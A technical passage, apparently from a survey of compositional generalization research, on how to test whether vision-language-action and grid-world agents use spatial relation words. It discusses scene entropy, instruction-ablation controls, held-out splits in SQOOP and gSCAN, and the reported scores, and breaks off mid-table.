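Distractors make the relation necessary within one scene. A related question, for a whole training set, is how much an agent could infer from the starting scene before reading anything. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues proposed a measure of this with RoboFollow, their benchmark for robot-control models. They call it scene entropy, and it is the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known:

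*H*(*T* | *S*) = −Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₜ *p*(*t* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*t* | *s*).

*T* is the task, with paraphrases counted as one task. *S* is the starting scene, defined by the objects, the areas where they may lie and their visible states. Small random shifts within those areas therefore don't create a new scene. The share of demonstrations that start from scene *s* is *p*(*s*), and *p*(*t* | *s*) is the share of those that belong to task *t*. The result is in bits. Zero means the scene alone determines the task, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely tasks.

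If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula reduces to Σₛ (*K*ₛ/*K*) log₂ *K*ₛ, where *K*ₛ is the number of tasks that share scene *s* and *K* is the total. The eight-object grid with its five commands has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four, which gives

(64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.807 + (4/75) × 2 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits.

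Guo and colleagues compare this with 0.880 bits for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that researchers commonly use to train and test vision-language-action models. That figure is the average of four suites. Spatial and Object have 0 bits because each of their tasks has its own starting scene. Long has 0.200 bits, the value that results when two of ten tasks share a scene and the other eight each have their own. Goal has 3.322 bits (log₂ 10) because its ten tasks share one scene, and it is the only suite nearly as demanding as RoboFollow by this measure.

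Scene entropy counts tasks regardless of which words distinguish them, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the agent needs the relation word. RoboFollow's spatial scene has 16 training tasks, which give it 4 bits of entropy, but the commands describe the block to pick up in only three ways: right of the red ball, left of the green ball, or in front of the red cylinder. Each reference object appears with only one relation in these descriptions, so an agent could learn which block to pick up from "red ball" alone and ignore "right of". Only the descriptions of where to put the block down pair the same reference object with different relations.

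A second gap is that high entropy forces an agent to use the sentence, but the agent may use it only as a label for a memorized movement. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) noted that in LIBERO the instruction alone also identifies the task almost with certainty. They ran π0.5 in 381 trials with altered scenes or commands. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a movement from training that belonged to the original task, another task or a mixture. In 27%, it did what the new situation required, at least approximately. Vision still guided the arm. In nine trials, the researchers both swapped and shifted two objects, and the arm tracked the shift but went for the wrong object every time.

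Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six vision-language-action models for a different object in a familiar scene and found both kinds of shortcut. The new instruction had almost no effect on three models, which went to the place for the scene's original task. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. Scenes with high entropy would penalize the first group but might not affect the second. A further experiment suggests that π0.5 uses a sentence as both a label and a description. After the target had moved, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 trials. That number rose to 64 when Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct connection from instruction to action, and fell to zero when they blocked the route through the image.

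A training set rules out both shortcuts only if the same scene occurs with different commands, the same command occurs in scenes that require different actions, and the scene and command together determine the action. If *A* is the required action, *S* the scene and *L* the command, then *H*(*A* | *S*) and *H*(*A* | *L*) must both be well above zero, and *H*(*A* | *S*, *L*) must be zero. Chen, Hou and colleagues met the missing second condition by adding mirrored and shifted scenes with unchanged commands, along with a training step that pairs each scene with its altered version. The success rate after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. Their first attempt failed the third condition. On the Object suite, mirroring scenes front to back changed the required action but left the camera images too similar to tell apart, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

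### Three controls to run first

Before building new scenes, a tester can learn a good deal by changing only the instruction. The simplest control replaces it with a blank or meaningless text. An agent that still succeeds didn't need the instruction. On LIBERO, the outcome can closely follow scene entropy. The table combines results from Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which used gibberish and empty instructions, and *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something".

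| LIBERO suite | Scene entropy | OpenVLA-OFT, unreadable instruction | π0.5, unreadable instruction | π0, generic command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 bits | 97–100% | 62–72% | 43.4% |
| Spatial | 0 bits | 61–64% | 76–79% | 29.2% |
| Goal | 3.322 bits | 10–13% | 7–12% | 2.2% |

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found in *LIBERO-Plus* that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction. *DeRail* (2026) reports success rates of 1.6% to 12.8% on Goal for five policies after the original instruction was replaced, and in *TurboVLA* (2026) removing language also lowered success most on Goal. The remaining success rate on Goal, roughly 10%, is what we would expect from a relation-blind policy with ten tasks in one scene. Xie and Alanwar saw the policies fall back on one default task, which is the right one about a tenth of the time.

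Failure under a blank instruction is harder to interpret than success. In the Object and Spatial suites, the scene alone is enough to identify the task, yet π0 failed more than half the time on both, probably because the odd instruction disrupted it. A valid instruction for another task in the same scene avoids this problem. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on this idea, which records whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. When Xie and Alanwar swapped instructions this way, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of the Goal trials and in at most 1% of the Object trials.

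The other two controls remove or reverse the relation word itself. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) did both in *Which way is 'right'?*, using agents that follow written routes through scanned buildings. They masked "left" and "right" in the instructions, then replaced each with the other. VLN-BERT, which chooses among complete candidate routes, reached the goal in 55.90% of trials with the original text, 55.56% with the words masked and 56.07% with them reversed. Masking the nouns cut its score to 43.68%, so it relied on the landmarks and ignored the directions. Recurrent-VLN-BERT, which chooses one step at a time, fell from 62.75% to 54.66% with the words masked and 46.70% with them reversed. Reversing the words lowered its score more than masking them did, which is good evidence that it used them. It still succeeded in nearly half of the reversed trials, presumably because the landmarks were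 often enough to find the way.

Reversal is most informative when the reversed command has its own correct answer, as it does in the eight-object grid. There, different agents should make these choices:

| Agent | "North of a red circle" | Relation word removed | "South of a red circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the relation | A | A or D | D |
| Reads any relation as "next to" | A or D | A or D | A or D |
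| Uses only "blue square" | A, B, C or D | A, B, C or D | A, B, C or D |

If reversing the relation makes an agent stop going to A but doesn't make it go to D, the agent responds to the change in the sentence but doesn't apply the new relation correctly. Even an agent that learned a separate rule for each whole phrase would go to A for the original sentence and D for the reversed one, if its training contained both phrases.

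## Choosing which combinations to hold out

Testers can detect an agent that has a separate rule for each whole phrase only by using combinations held out of training. They can make a command such as "walk to the blue square north of the green cylinder" new to the agent in several ways, which don't all test the same ability.

### Five kinds of split

| What training leaves out | What training still contains | What a pass requires |
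|---|---|---|
| Blue square and green cylinder together, under any relation | Each of them with every relation and other partners | Target and reference words that work independently of each other |
| Green cylinder in any "north of" command | Green cylinder with other relations, "north of" with other objects | A relation word that works for any object |
| Green cylinder as reference object | Green cylinder as target object | An object word with the same meaning in both roles |
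| "South-west of" | "South of", "west of" and other diagonals | Directions that combine |
| Some placements of the two objects | The same sentence with the objects elsewhere | A sentence that isn't tied to a place |

A new pair of objects is easy to build, but it doesn't detect an agent that has learned a separate rule for each phrase, such as "north of the green cylinder". That agent has already seen the phrase in training with, say, a red circle as the target, and now only has to look for a blue square in the same cell. Removing the green cylinder from every "north of" command in training does detect such an agent.

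Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran this stricter kind of test with verbs in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*. In a simulated room, they trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. It then lifted the others on command almost without error. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had only lifted those objects before.

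A role split can withhold an object either as a target or as a reference object. In the relational version of gSCAN, Qiu and colleagues never used yellow squares as targets in training, so the agent knew them only as reference objects. They also withheld "south west" while keeping "south", "west" and "south east". Other diagonals have to stay in training so the agent can learn whether a diagonal means the next cell at an angle or anywhere in that quarter of the grid. In gSCAN's original direction split, targets never lie south-west of the agent during training, as Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020) explain in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, so that split tests a new route rather than a new relation word.

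Layout changes such as RoboFollow's object swaps, in the last row of the table, are the weakest test of the relation because the sentence is familiar. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) taught small networks to match pictures with captions such as "X is on the left of Y". The networks first learned to recognize single objects in new positions, then familiar pairs in new layouts, and finally pairs that had never appeared together. Testing only new layouts may therefore measure an earlier stage of learning than testing new pairs would.

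### When a held-out test is fair

A failure is informative only if the agent could have learned the rule from its training. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formalized this condition for tasks that a learner can solve in steps, such as arithmetic. The training data must include every input that each operation may have to handle. Their smallest example has eight logical sentences built from "if … then", "not" and an operation that changes nothing. Four training sentences are enough, because "if … then" operates on truth values and those four cover every pairing of true and false.

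Spatial relations can also be learned from fewer combinations. "North of" relates two positions, so an agent that can already find each object needs to see the relation with a good range of positions, not with every pair of objects. By this standard, a handful of commands per object could be enough. But the learner that Geiger and colleagues used to define fairness knows the order of the steps and receives the correct result of each one, whereas an agent trained on demonstrations sees only the final actions. Meeting the fairness condition therefore guarantees that some learner could pass the test, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network should be expected to.

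An ordinary network also needs training commands that pair each object with at least two others, preferably both when it is the target and when it is the reference object. If the blue square is only ever north, south, east or west of the green cylinder, the words "green cylinder" are redundant whenever the target is a blue square, and the agent can ignore them and still get every training command right.

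Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, proved that two can be enough in an ideal case. Suppose that a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, and that this list is the sum of one list for the colour and another for the shape. Then

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle,

so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. If the sums hold exactly, two combinations per colour and per shape suffice to classify all the rest. The networks that they trained came close to such sums only after seeing more than 75% of the combinations.

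*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) describes the boundary more generally. A learner may treat two input fragments as interchangeable if they have produced the same output wherever the training data allow a comparison. The paper uses "coverage" for all the inputs a learner can reach from its training examples through chains of such swaps. A learner that works only by swapping fragments has no basis for an answer outside the coverage. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a related condition, module coverage, for networks that must combine familiar operations into new tasks.

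Each word must also appear often enough in training for the agent to learn it. The tester can confirm this before the held-out test by checking that the agent handles each object and relation from the held-out combinations when it appears in familiar ones.

### How much a split leaves in training

Coverage largely decides how hard a split is. Take a world with 12 kinds of object, such as gSCAN's three shapes in four colours, and four relations. A target, a relation and a reference object of another kind form a triple, and there are

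12 × 4 × 11 = 528

of them. Withholding the green square and the blue circle as a pair removes two orders times four relations, or 8 triples. Both orders have to go, because "the green square north of the blue circle" and "the blue circle south of the green square" describe the same arrangement. Training still contains 520 triples, or 98.5% of the total, and each of the two objects still occurs with 10 of its 11 possible partners in both roles.

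Passing such a split shows little, because the agent has seen so many similar commands that it can succeed with separate rules that each cover a few objects. Qiu and colleagues withheld this same pair, and all four networks they tested scored within half a point of their results on random test items.

The stricter splits remove more triples, but still only a small share. Taking one object out of all "north of" commands removes 22 triples (4.2%), and never using it as a reference object removes 44 (8.3%). These splits are harder mainly because of which triples they remove. Under the first, the agent gets no "north of" commands involving that object in training. But it can still learn the relation from 11 other kinds of object, so even passing this split doesn't show how much variety in objects it needed.

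### SQOOP

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) made that variety the main variable in *Systematic Generalization*. Their data set, SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), pairs small pictures of five scattered letters and digits with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. When the answer is no, the picture still contains an A and a B, with an A to the left of some other character and some other character to the left of a B, so checking only half of the question isn't enough to answer it.

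For each character in the first position, Bahdanau and colleagues drew 1, 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners for the second position. They trained networks on those pairs with all four relations and tested them on the remaining pairs. A control version included all 35 partners. Every training set had a million examples, so fewer partners meant more pictures per question (about 6,900 with one partner and 390 with 18).

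Four of the networks were generic, with no built-in knowledge of how the questions are put together. Two of them couldn't learn the task at any setting. The other two, FiLM and MAC, got over 99% right on the control version. FiLM uses the question to adjust how an image network processes the picture. MAC works in 12 steps and can focus on different words of the question at each step.

The rest were neural module networks, in which researchers connect small networks, called modules, to suit the question. In the tree layout, two modules each receive the picture and one of the object words, and a third combines their outputs according to the relation word. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next, so the module for the second object can use only the information about the picture that the first has kept.

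| Partners per character | Questions in training | MAC | Tree, words assigned by hand | Tree, words learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 (2.9%) | 86.3% | nearly 100% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 288 (5.7%) | 90.8% | nearly 100% | 97.2% |
| 18 | 2,592 (51.4%) | 99.5% | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

FiLM scored 65.3% with one partner, where guessing gives 50%. Both generic networks improved as the number of partners rose from 2 to 18. Even at 18, some of their runs still got about 2% of the answers wrong, which Bahdanau and colleagues counted as a failure because the questions are so simple.

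The chain did worse than the generic networks. It scored barely above chance with one partner and failed even with 18, although it learned all the questions when training included them. Five chain networks trained with one partner hardly agreed on the test questions, so they were probably close to guessing. Since the chain and the tree use the same modules, the difference between them must come from how the modules are connected.

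MAC's average doesn't show how much its runs differed. With one partner, 3 of 15 runs got about 99.5% right and the others did much worse. In the successful runs, some steps focused on the first object word and others on the second, so MAC had learned to divide the work much as the tree does, without that division being built in. A tester who trained MAC only once could have reported either result.

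SQOOP's one-partner setting also combines two kinds of split, because some test questions put a character in a new role as well as a new pair. The sampling ensures that every character appears on the left of a training question, but not that it appears on the right. On average, about 13 of the 36 characters never appear on the right in training, and more than a third of the test questions put one of them there. The tree handles these questions because it finds a character in either role with the same kind of module, set by the same word.

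At the other end of the scale, with 18 partners, the test is also easier because about half of its questions have an equivalent in training. For example, the test question "Is there an A left of a B?" is equivalent to the training question "Is there a B right of an A?" The scores at different settings therefore reflect more than the number of partners.

### Learning the layout instead of supplying it

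The tree's success depended on people who knew the form of the questions. Bahdanau and colleagues next let training choose between the tree and the chain by adjusting the probability of each. They tried two types of module. With one partner per character, the starting point mattered a great deal:

| Starting probability of the tree | Final probability, two module types | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
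| 10% | 8% and 0% | 68.1% and 52.5% |
| 50% | 56% and 94% | 98.4% and 99.2% |
| 90% | 96% and 100% | 99.8% and 99.6% |

The network that ended at 56% got most answers right without strongly favouring either layout. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested its two layouts separately, the tree was about 99% accurate and the chain about 60%. The blend presumably did well because the tree's answers outweighed the chain's near-guesses. With 18 partners, the same type of module moved from 50% to 99% in favour of the tree, because the greater variety pushed training towards the better layout. Starting at 10% was still a handicap, and only one of the two module types ever recovered from it.

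Another experiment used a fixed tree but let each module learn which words of the question to use. Accuracy rose from 72.8% with one partner to 97.2% with two (last column of the SQOOP table), and nine out of ten runs with two partners were almost perfect. The likely reason is the redundancy described above. When each first character has only one partner, a network can answer every training question without reading the second object word, so no module has to learn to use it.

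### Missing structure or missing variety

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that modularity may not be enough and that networks may also need something that explicitly favors systematic solutions. The tree-structured network succeeded with the same training data as the networks that failed, which is good evidence that structure helps. The other reading is that the failed networks learned rules that were valid for their training data, because the few combinations in it fitted other rules as well as the intended one.

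*Relational Structural Causal Models* proves a strong version of this second point. In its example, a car brakes if any traffic signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians. Under a rival rule, the car brakes if an odd number of signals do. As long as no car in the data has more than one signal, the two rules make identical predictions, however many scenes the learner sees. For a car with two signals that both show "walk" and no pedestrian in its path, the first rule gives an 80% chance of braking and the second gives 20%. Adding signals is a bigger change than pairing objects in a new way, but the same argument applies, because a rule that treats "left of" correctly for every pair in the training data and wrongly for all others will always fit that data.

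Training data alone never determine the answer for a held-out combination, so every learner that passes the test relies on some further assumption. The tree's assumption is visible in its layout. The practical question is how far a more varied training set can lead an ordinary network to the same rule.

Hill and colleagues found that the number of words an agent sees negated in training can make a large difference to how well it handles new ones. They told their agent to find something that was "not a box" in a room with a box and one other object, and tested it on object words that had not appeared with "not" in training. Accuracy was 40% after training with 6 negated words, 60% with 40 and 78% with 100. The 40% score is below chance, and they suspected that the agent took "not a box" to mean one of the other objects from its negation training, which fits the training data perfectly. The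 network was the same throughout, so its design can't explain the improvement. An accuracy of 78% is still far from a reliable grasp of "not".

Yamamoto and colleagues provide the closest evidence on spatial words. Their pictures were rows of ten cells. In one setting, they trained on 20 objects shown alone but only 15 of them shown in pairs, then tested on pairs of the other five. Accuracy on such unseen pairs rose with the number of objects in the training pairs, but showing each pair in more layouts made little difference. In a version with four-by-four pictures, accuracy reached 98%.

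Yamamoto and colleagues also found how a simplified version of the network distinguished left from right. Parts of it gave steadily more weight to an object the farther it lay toward one side, whatever the object was. When the researchers removed this effect, the network could no longer do so. Variety had led it to learn a rule about positions instead of a list of pairs. Structure also mattered, because when the captions used both "left of" and "right of", a text network with two layers generalized but one with a single layer did not.

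Variety also mattered more than volume in work on colours and shapes. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained each image generator on about 15,000 pictures and varied how many colours each shape came in. With two colours per shape, the generators drew about 40% of the unseen combinations correctly. With four, they drew between 59% and 100% correctly, and with six or more, 100%. Variety wasn't enough when the task combined shape with the number of objects. Even after training on three quarters of the combinations, the generators got only 10% of the shapes right, and in most of the pictures the objects ran together.

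More examples of the same combinations help much less. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that they slightly lowered accuracy on new pairings of shape and colour. When Uselis and colleagues quadrupled their training pictures, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones. In that experiment, though, each colour appeared with only one shape and each shape with only one colour, so a network could infer one from the other, and more pictures of the same kind couldn't have corrected that.

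Two studies from 2026 suggest that structure helps most when variety is low. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared standard image encoders with object-centric ones, which summarize a picture as a short list with roughly one entry per object. The networks answered questions about objects with new combinations of properties. In one set of pictures, with medium variety and a small network to produce the answers, the object-centric encoder scored 71.1% and the standard one 58.8%. With high variety and a larger answering network, the standard encoder scored 85.4% and the object-centric one 82.5%.

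Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering network a list of every object's true properties instead of the picture. The network was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on new ones dropped notably when training variety was low, so an accurate description of the objects doesn't make up for combinations missing from training.

Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, used SQOOP to test a network that divides the picture among modules and lets them exchange messages. It outscored six other networks at the three lowest numbers of partners, by 5.1 points at the hardest setting. They had designed it to test a particular way of timing the messages, but a variant without that timing did equally well, so the advantage probably came from the division into modules. They left Bahdanau and colleagues' tree out of the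 comparison because it needs a layout supplied by hand.

The evidence is consistent with a trade-off in which the more variety a network sees, the less it needs the right built-in structure, and vice versa. We have no reason to expect this trade-off to be the same for every task. Six colours per shape were enough for an image generator, but Yamamoto and colleagues point out that colour and shape belong to a single object, while "left of" compares the positions of two objects.

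To measure how a particular agent's test performance depends on the number of partners each kind of object has in training, a tester can vary that number and keep the test items fixed. The tester numbers the 12 kinds of object like the hours on a clock. Training pairs each kind only with its nearest neighbours on both sides, in both roles and under all four relations. The test uses only opposites, such as 12 and 6. Increasing the neighbours on each side from one to five raises each kind's partners from 2 to 10 and the training triples from 96 to 480, while the test keeps the same 48 triples. The number of demonstrations should stay constant, as in SQOOP, and each setting needs several training runs.

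If the score rises with the number of partners, the earlier failures came at least partly from too little variety. If it stays low at ten partners even though the agent handles familiar pairs well, more pairings are unlikely to help, and the network's design becomes the most likely cause. Opposites are still only new pairs, so this version can't detect an agent that has learned a separate rule for each phrase. To detect one, the tester can vary how many kinds of object occur with "north of" in training, for example from three to nine, and test the relation on three kinds that never occur with it.

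## Grid-world tests with gSCAN's spatial-relation splits

In SQOOP, a network only has to answer yes or no. In gSCAN, an agent also has to act on a command by walking to an object, and researchers have now tried more than a dozen methods on it. But the original commands contain no relations between objects. They consist of a verb (walk, push or pull), a description of the target and sometimes an adverb such as "while spinning". Ruis and colleagues designed seven held-out splits, B to H, that share one training set, and most of them test new combinations of these words. Only split D involves a direction, which the command does not state.

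### Split D and the route to the south-west

Split D, the direction split from the last section, withholds targets south-west of the agent. The command is still something like "walk to a blue square", and only the route is new. The agent starts facing east, and the demonstrations go along the row first. For a target two rows and two columns away, a plain walking command therefore has these answers:

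| Target lies to the | Expected actions | In training |
|---|---|---|
| North-east | walk, walk, turn left, walk, walk | yes |
| South-east | walk, walk, turn right, walk, walk | yes |
| North-west | turn left, turn left, walk, walk, turn right, walk, walk | yes |
| South-west | turn left, turn left, walk, walk, turn left, walk, walk | no |

The last route combines familiar pieces in a new way. In training, an agent that has turned left twice and walked west on a plain walking command either stops there or turns right, but never turns left a third time.

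Ruis and colleagues tested a standard network and the same network trained with extra examples made by recombining parts of sentences. Both scored 0% in every run. The standard network still ended in the target's row or column in 63.1% of trials, usually because it walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a stronger network, which finished in the right row in 45.3% of trials, in the right column in 32.9%, in neither in 21.8%, and never in both. A cell picked at random would share the target's row or column less than a third of the time.

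These end points suggest that the networks had located the target but could not produce the route to it. Ruis and colleagues also found that attention, the set of weights that determines how much each grid cell contributes to the next action, was concentrated on the correct cell. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because attention can be on the correct cell even in failures that Ruis and colleagues attributed to not identifying the target. Sikarwar and colleagues pointed out that this happened in about half of the failed trials on the split with red squares as targets.

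Sikarwar and colleagues tested this more directly by adding the number of the target's cell to the command, so the network no longer had to locate the target. Accuracy on split D stayed at 0.0%.

*Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) changed how the network produces its actions. Normally the network generates the whole sequence from the starting grid and has to keep track of the agent's position. *Recursive Decoding* instead updates the grid after every action and feeds it back to the network. Once the agent has walked far enough west, the target lies due south, which is a familiar situation. This change alone raised the score to 3.1%, and combining it with random starting headings raised it to 43.6%.

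Random headings without the updated grid gave only 0.28%. An agent that faces west can reach a target in the south-west with *walk, turn left, walk*, the same symbols that take an east-facing agent to the north-east. The network therefore failed even though it had already produced many of the required sequences in training with random headings. It seems to have trouble choosing a route for an unfamiliar layout, not just producing an unfamiliar sequence.

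Exact match also understates what the repaired agent could do. On plain walking commands, the agent reached the target in 86% of trials, and in more than a third of those it took a valid route that differed from the demonstrated one.

Split D tests navigation, so an agent could fail every item in it and still pick out the right object for "the square south-west of the circle". Someone testing relation words should check that the held-out items need only familiar routes, or a navigation failure will look like a failure to understand the relation.

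### Adding a second object to the command

Qiu and colleagues concluded that the splits still unsolved in gSCAN had little to do with linking words to the scene, so they built new splits that make this linking harder. Every command in their 2021 extension relates a target to a reference object, either by "next to" or by one of eight compass directions. The 18 sentence templates give about 32,000 different commands and 260,000 examples. Each command therefore appears in only about eight scenes, compared with an average of 177 for commands in the original training set.

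The reference object is always in a cell next to the target. "North of" means the next cell up, as in the running example, and "south west of" means the next cell diagonally down and to the left. These scenes can't show how an agent would judge objects that are farther apart.

The scene generator adds lookalikes with the target's size, colour and shape. Some, like squares B and D in the eight-object grid, have their own neighbour and can show that an agent ignores the reference object's colour or the direction. A lookalike with no neighbour can show only that an agent ignores the whole relational phrase.

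The generator adds "up to" a certain number of lookalikes, and Qiu and colleagues don't report how often each kind occurs or how many scenes have none. The score of a policy that ignores spatial relations is therefore unknown, which makes some of the results below harder to interpret.

The six splits share one training set:

| Split | Kept out of training | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
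| I | Nothing systematic | Follow familiar kinds of command in new scenes |
| II | Red squares, as target or reference object | Combine a known colour and shape, in either role |
| III | Green squares together with blue circles | Handle a new pair of known objects |
| IV | Yellow squares as target | Walk to a kind of object known only as a reference object |
| V | "North of" | Extract "north" from "north east" and "north west" |
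| VI | "South west of" | Combine "south" and "west" |

Split V requires taking a familiar phrase apart, while split VI requires putting one together. The running example, "walk to the blue square north of the red circle", would be a test item in split V.

Despite its name, "visual", split II can also expose an agent that has a separate rule for each whole phrase. Red squares never serve as reference objects in training, so such an agent would have no rule for "north of a red square" or "next to a red square". Split III can't expose this kind of agent because it withholds only a pair.

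### The 2021 scores

Qiu and colleagues compared three existing designs with their own transformer, which processes the words and the grid in separate streams connected by six layers of cross-modal attention. In each layer, every word draws information from the cells that seem relevant to it, and every cell does the same with the words. A second part of the network then outputs the actions. The table gives exact-match scores for this transformer with and without cross-modal attention, and for the standard network from the original gSCAN study.

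| Split | Standard network | Cross-modal transformer | Without cross-modal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, random | 86.5% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| II, red squares | 40.1% | 64.4% | 46.7% |
| III, new pair | 86.1% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| IV, new target | 5.5% | 49.6% | 10.8% |
| V, "north of" | 81.4% | 59.3% | 86.3% |
| VI, "south west of" | 81.8% | 49.5% | 87.1% |

The new pair in III, as we saw, cost none of the networks anything.

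On split IV, the standard network's 5.5% is too low to come from guessing. An agent that ignored the relation and walked to a random yellow square would do so badly only if the scene had more than 15 of them. The network had probably learned never to stop at a yellow square, a rule that fits every training example. The cross-modal transformer avoided this error about half the time. Its average on splits II and IV was well above the standard network's, so the extra attention clearly helped it find objects with a new combination of colour and shape, or in a new role.

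### Why removing attention helped with new directions

The order is reversed on splits V and VI, where the cross-modal transformer was the worst of the four networks. Removing its cross-modal attention raised its score by 27 points on "north of" and 38 on "south west of", but lowered it by 18 points on split II and 39 on split IV.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether the cross-modal transformer did poorly on directions in general. On familiar directions, it scored slightly higher than the reduced version, with 95.5% against 93.1% for "north west" and "north east", and 95.4% against 93.9% for "south" and "west". It had fitted the training relations more closely but generalized less well to new ones. The researchers suggest that it overfitted to some aspect of the training data, but they did not identify which.

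In these splits, finding a yellow square means matching two words to one cell, which suits direct comparison between words and cells. Understanding "south west" requires the network to process "south" and "west" separately before combining them. It is plausible that a network that connects words to cells from the first layer may instead learn "south east" as a single unit for one particular neighbouring cell, leaving it with no separate representation of "south" to reuse.

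The high scores could also come from an agent that treats any unfamiliar direction as "next to". Such an agent would still find the correct blue square beside a red circle, unless a lookalike (another blue square) stood on a different side of a red circle. If such lookalikes are rare, an agent could score 86% on V without knowing what "north" means by itself. The reduced transformer scored about seven points lower on new directions than on familiar ones. That loss could be small because the model handled the new direction fairly well or because the direction seldom mattered. Scoring only the scenes that contain such a lookalike would show which explanation is right. The cross-modal transformer's scores are easier to interpret, because its drop from 95% to 50% clearly shows that it did not generalize.

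### The amount of training data

Qiu and colleagues also trained the transformer on random subsets of the data. On most splits, old and new, its scores began to drop markedly when it was trained on less than about 40% of the examples, or roughly 104,000 for the relational data. The version without cross-modal attention scored lower on the relational splits with any reduction in data, so its good results on V and VI depended on having the full set.

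Qiu and colleagues then made the world smaller by removing cylinders and the relation "next to", which left about 74,000 training examples. The transformer now needed a larger share of the data, more than 80%, although the number of examples it needed fell to about 59,000. They suggest that the share rose because the transformer saw fewer combinations. Discarding examples at random removes both commands and scenes, so this experiment, unlike SQOOP, can't separate the effects of variety and volume. It does show how much data these networks need for a language of 20 words or fewer, when a person who knows "north" and "west" needs no examples of "north west".

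### How a transformer picks out the target

A year later Sikarwar and colleagues modified the cross-modal transformer and called the result GroCoT. Its exact-match scores were 99.9% on split I, 98.6% on II, 99.9% on III, 99.7% on IV, 99.5% on V and 96.5% on VI.

In the 2021 model, a convolutional network, which combines information from nearby cells, processed the grid before the transformer received it. GroCoT's transformer instead receives each cell separately, labelled with its row and column. GroCoT also alternates cross-modal layers with self-attention layers, in which words draw only on other words and cells only on other cells. The model can then process part of the structure of the words and the grid separately before combining them, which fits the idea that early mixing had caused the trouble with V and VI.

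It is unclear which change solved the relational splits, because Sikarwar and colleagues tested the changes separately only on ReaSCAN. There, on new pairs of objects, adding the self-attention layers to the older model raised accuracy from 79.8% to 89.2%, while adding only the row and column labels lowered it slightly. But ReaSCAN has no compass words, and the labels should be more useful for those.

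RefEx is a simpler task built to study how attention finds a target. The network receives a command such as "red cylinder" and a grid, and only has to identify the target's cell. A transformer with a single layer and a single attention head (one set of attention weights) got every test item right, including items with red circles, which never appeared in its training grids.

The network is small enough to describe completely. It gives each cell *i* a score and chooses the cell with the highest one. To a good approximation, the score is

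*L*ᵢ ≈ 2 + Σⱼ α*ᵢⱼ* *s*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the words of the command, α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention that cell *i* gives to word *j*, and *s*ⱼ is the amount that word *j* can add. The constant 2 is the same for every cell and doesn't affect the choice. The product is large if the object in the cell has the property that the word describes, and small if it doesn't. Take invented values of 3 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch. The command "red cylinder" then gives these scores:

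| Object in the cell | "Red" adds | "Cylinder" adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 3 | 3 | **8** |
| Blue cylinder | 0.1 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Red circle | 3 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Green square | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Colour and shape contribute separately, so the network needs no training examples of a particular pairing. The same kind of sum lets a network work out a red square from three other combinations in the ideal case of the last section. Sikarwar and colleagues also set the attention weights by hand according to this scheme, and the resulting network was correct on every split.

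Following a command that relates two objects takes more than one such step. In a version of RefEx with commands such as "small red circle, same shape, blue square", a one-layer network got 31.9% right on held-out objects and a two-layer network got 99.4%, after an adjustment to the training data. Sikarwar and colleagues suggest that one layer finds the reference object and the next uses it to find the target. This is a reasonable interpretation, but they described the computation in full only for commands without a relation. RefEx also covers only the relations same size, same colour and same shape, which have no direction, so it is still unexplained how GroCoT gets from a red circle to the cell north of it.

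### Whether new directions are a solved problem

A later study casts doubt on whether splits V and VI are solved, although GroCoT's scores suggest that the relational splits are. In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) trained two related networks ten times each. One was the cross-modal transformer with learned position labels in place of the convolutional network, and the other was a plain transformer that takes the grid and the command as one sequence. The last column shows results for their own method, DemoGen.

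| Split | GroCoT | Cross-modal transformer, retrained | Plain transformer | DemoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, random | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
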